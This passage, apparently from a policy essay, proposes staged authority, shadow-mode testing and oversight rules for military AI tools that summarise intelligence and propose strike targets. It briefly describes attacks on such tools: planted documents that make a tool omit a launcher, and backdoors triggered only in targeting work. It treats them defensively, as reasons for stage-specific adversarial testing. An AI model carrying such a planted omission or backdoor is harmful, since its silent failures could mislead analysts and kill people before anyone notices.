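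| 5 | Match weapons to targets | Attacks on the whole chain, including the damage estimate |

In *shadow mode*, the tool works on live data, but the people choosing targets don't see its output. Testers later compare its list with the one the analysts made. This keeps much of the benefit of learning through use without letting the tool's mistakes affect a strike. The comparison can also expose some silent failures, such as a launcher that the analysts found and the tool missed, but it won't reveal a decoy that fooled both.

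Staged authority fits the wording of the 30-day target. The strategy sets a deadline for getting a new model to users but doesn't specify what they may do with it, so a model could enter stage 1 within 30 days and reach stage 4 later. Section 1533 already ties the level of assessment to the risk of each use, and the House Armed Services Committee's text would require risk categories and conditions for temporary use. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the 30-day target alongside the binding requirements of the 2026 act. Stages would give programme managers a way to satisfy both.

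The conflict with the strategy arises at stages 4 and 5. The strategy says that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", but these stages would often use an older, tested model while its successor moved through the earlier stages. Running two models at once costs money, and the supplier has to keep supporting the old one. If the government bans that supplier, the unit may have to drop to a lower stage for a while.

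Even so, fielding in stages seems better than a single rule for all uses. Fielding need not wait for a full adversarial test when the tool summarises public documents and people can check the sources. The full test should come before the tool proposes targets in operations, because a silent failure there can kill people before anyone can notice it.

However, an analyst at stage 2 may choose targets from the tool's summaries, even though the tool has no authority to propose any. If a planted document makes the tool omit a launcher from a summary, the result is much the same as if the launcher had dropped off a ranked list. Software can keep the tool out of the strike-planning program, but it can't stop the analyst from relying on the summaries. Testers should therefore look at how a unit really uses the tool, and apply the stage 4 tests if its summaries regularly determine which targets the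 unit considers.

A good record at one stage is also weak evidence of how a tool will perform at the next. An enemy gains little by manipulating a tool that drafts supply requests, and a backdoor's trigger might appear only in targeting work. Promotion should depend on how the tool handles test attacks designed for the new stage, however long it has worked without trouble at the old one.

Withdrawing a unit's authority to use an AI tool is harder than granting it. After six months with the tool, the unit may have fewer analysts who can build a target list by hand, and its commander will resist losing the tool in the middle of a campaign. Someone outside the unit should decide whether to withdraw the authority, and the unit should practise working without the tool before it has to.

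War may also break out while the tool is at stage 2. A commander could then reasonably want stage 4 at once, because $b$ in the formula would have become much larger. A named officer could grant the extra authority for, say, fourteen days, keep the rule about a second source, and have the system log every recommendation for testers to examine while the operation continues. The grant should end automatically unless the officer renews it after reviewing the testers' findings, because nobody in a busy headquarters is likely to find time to cancel it.
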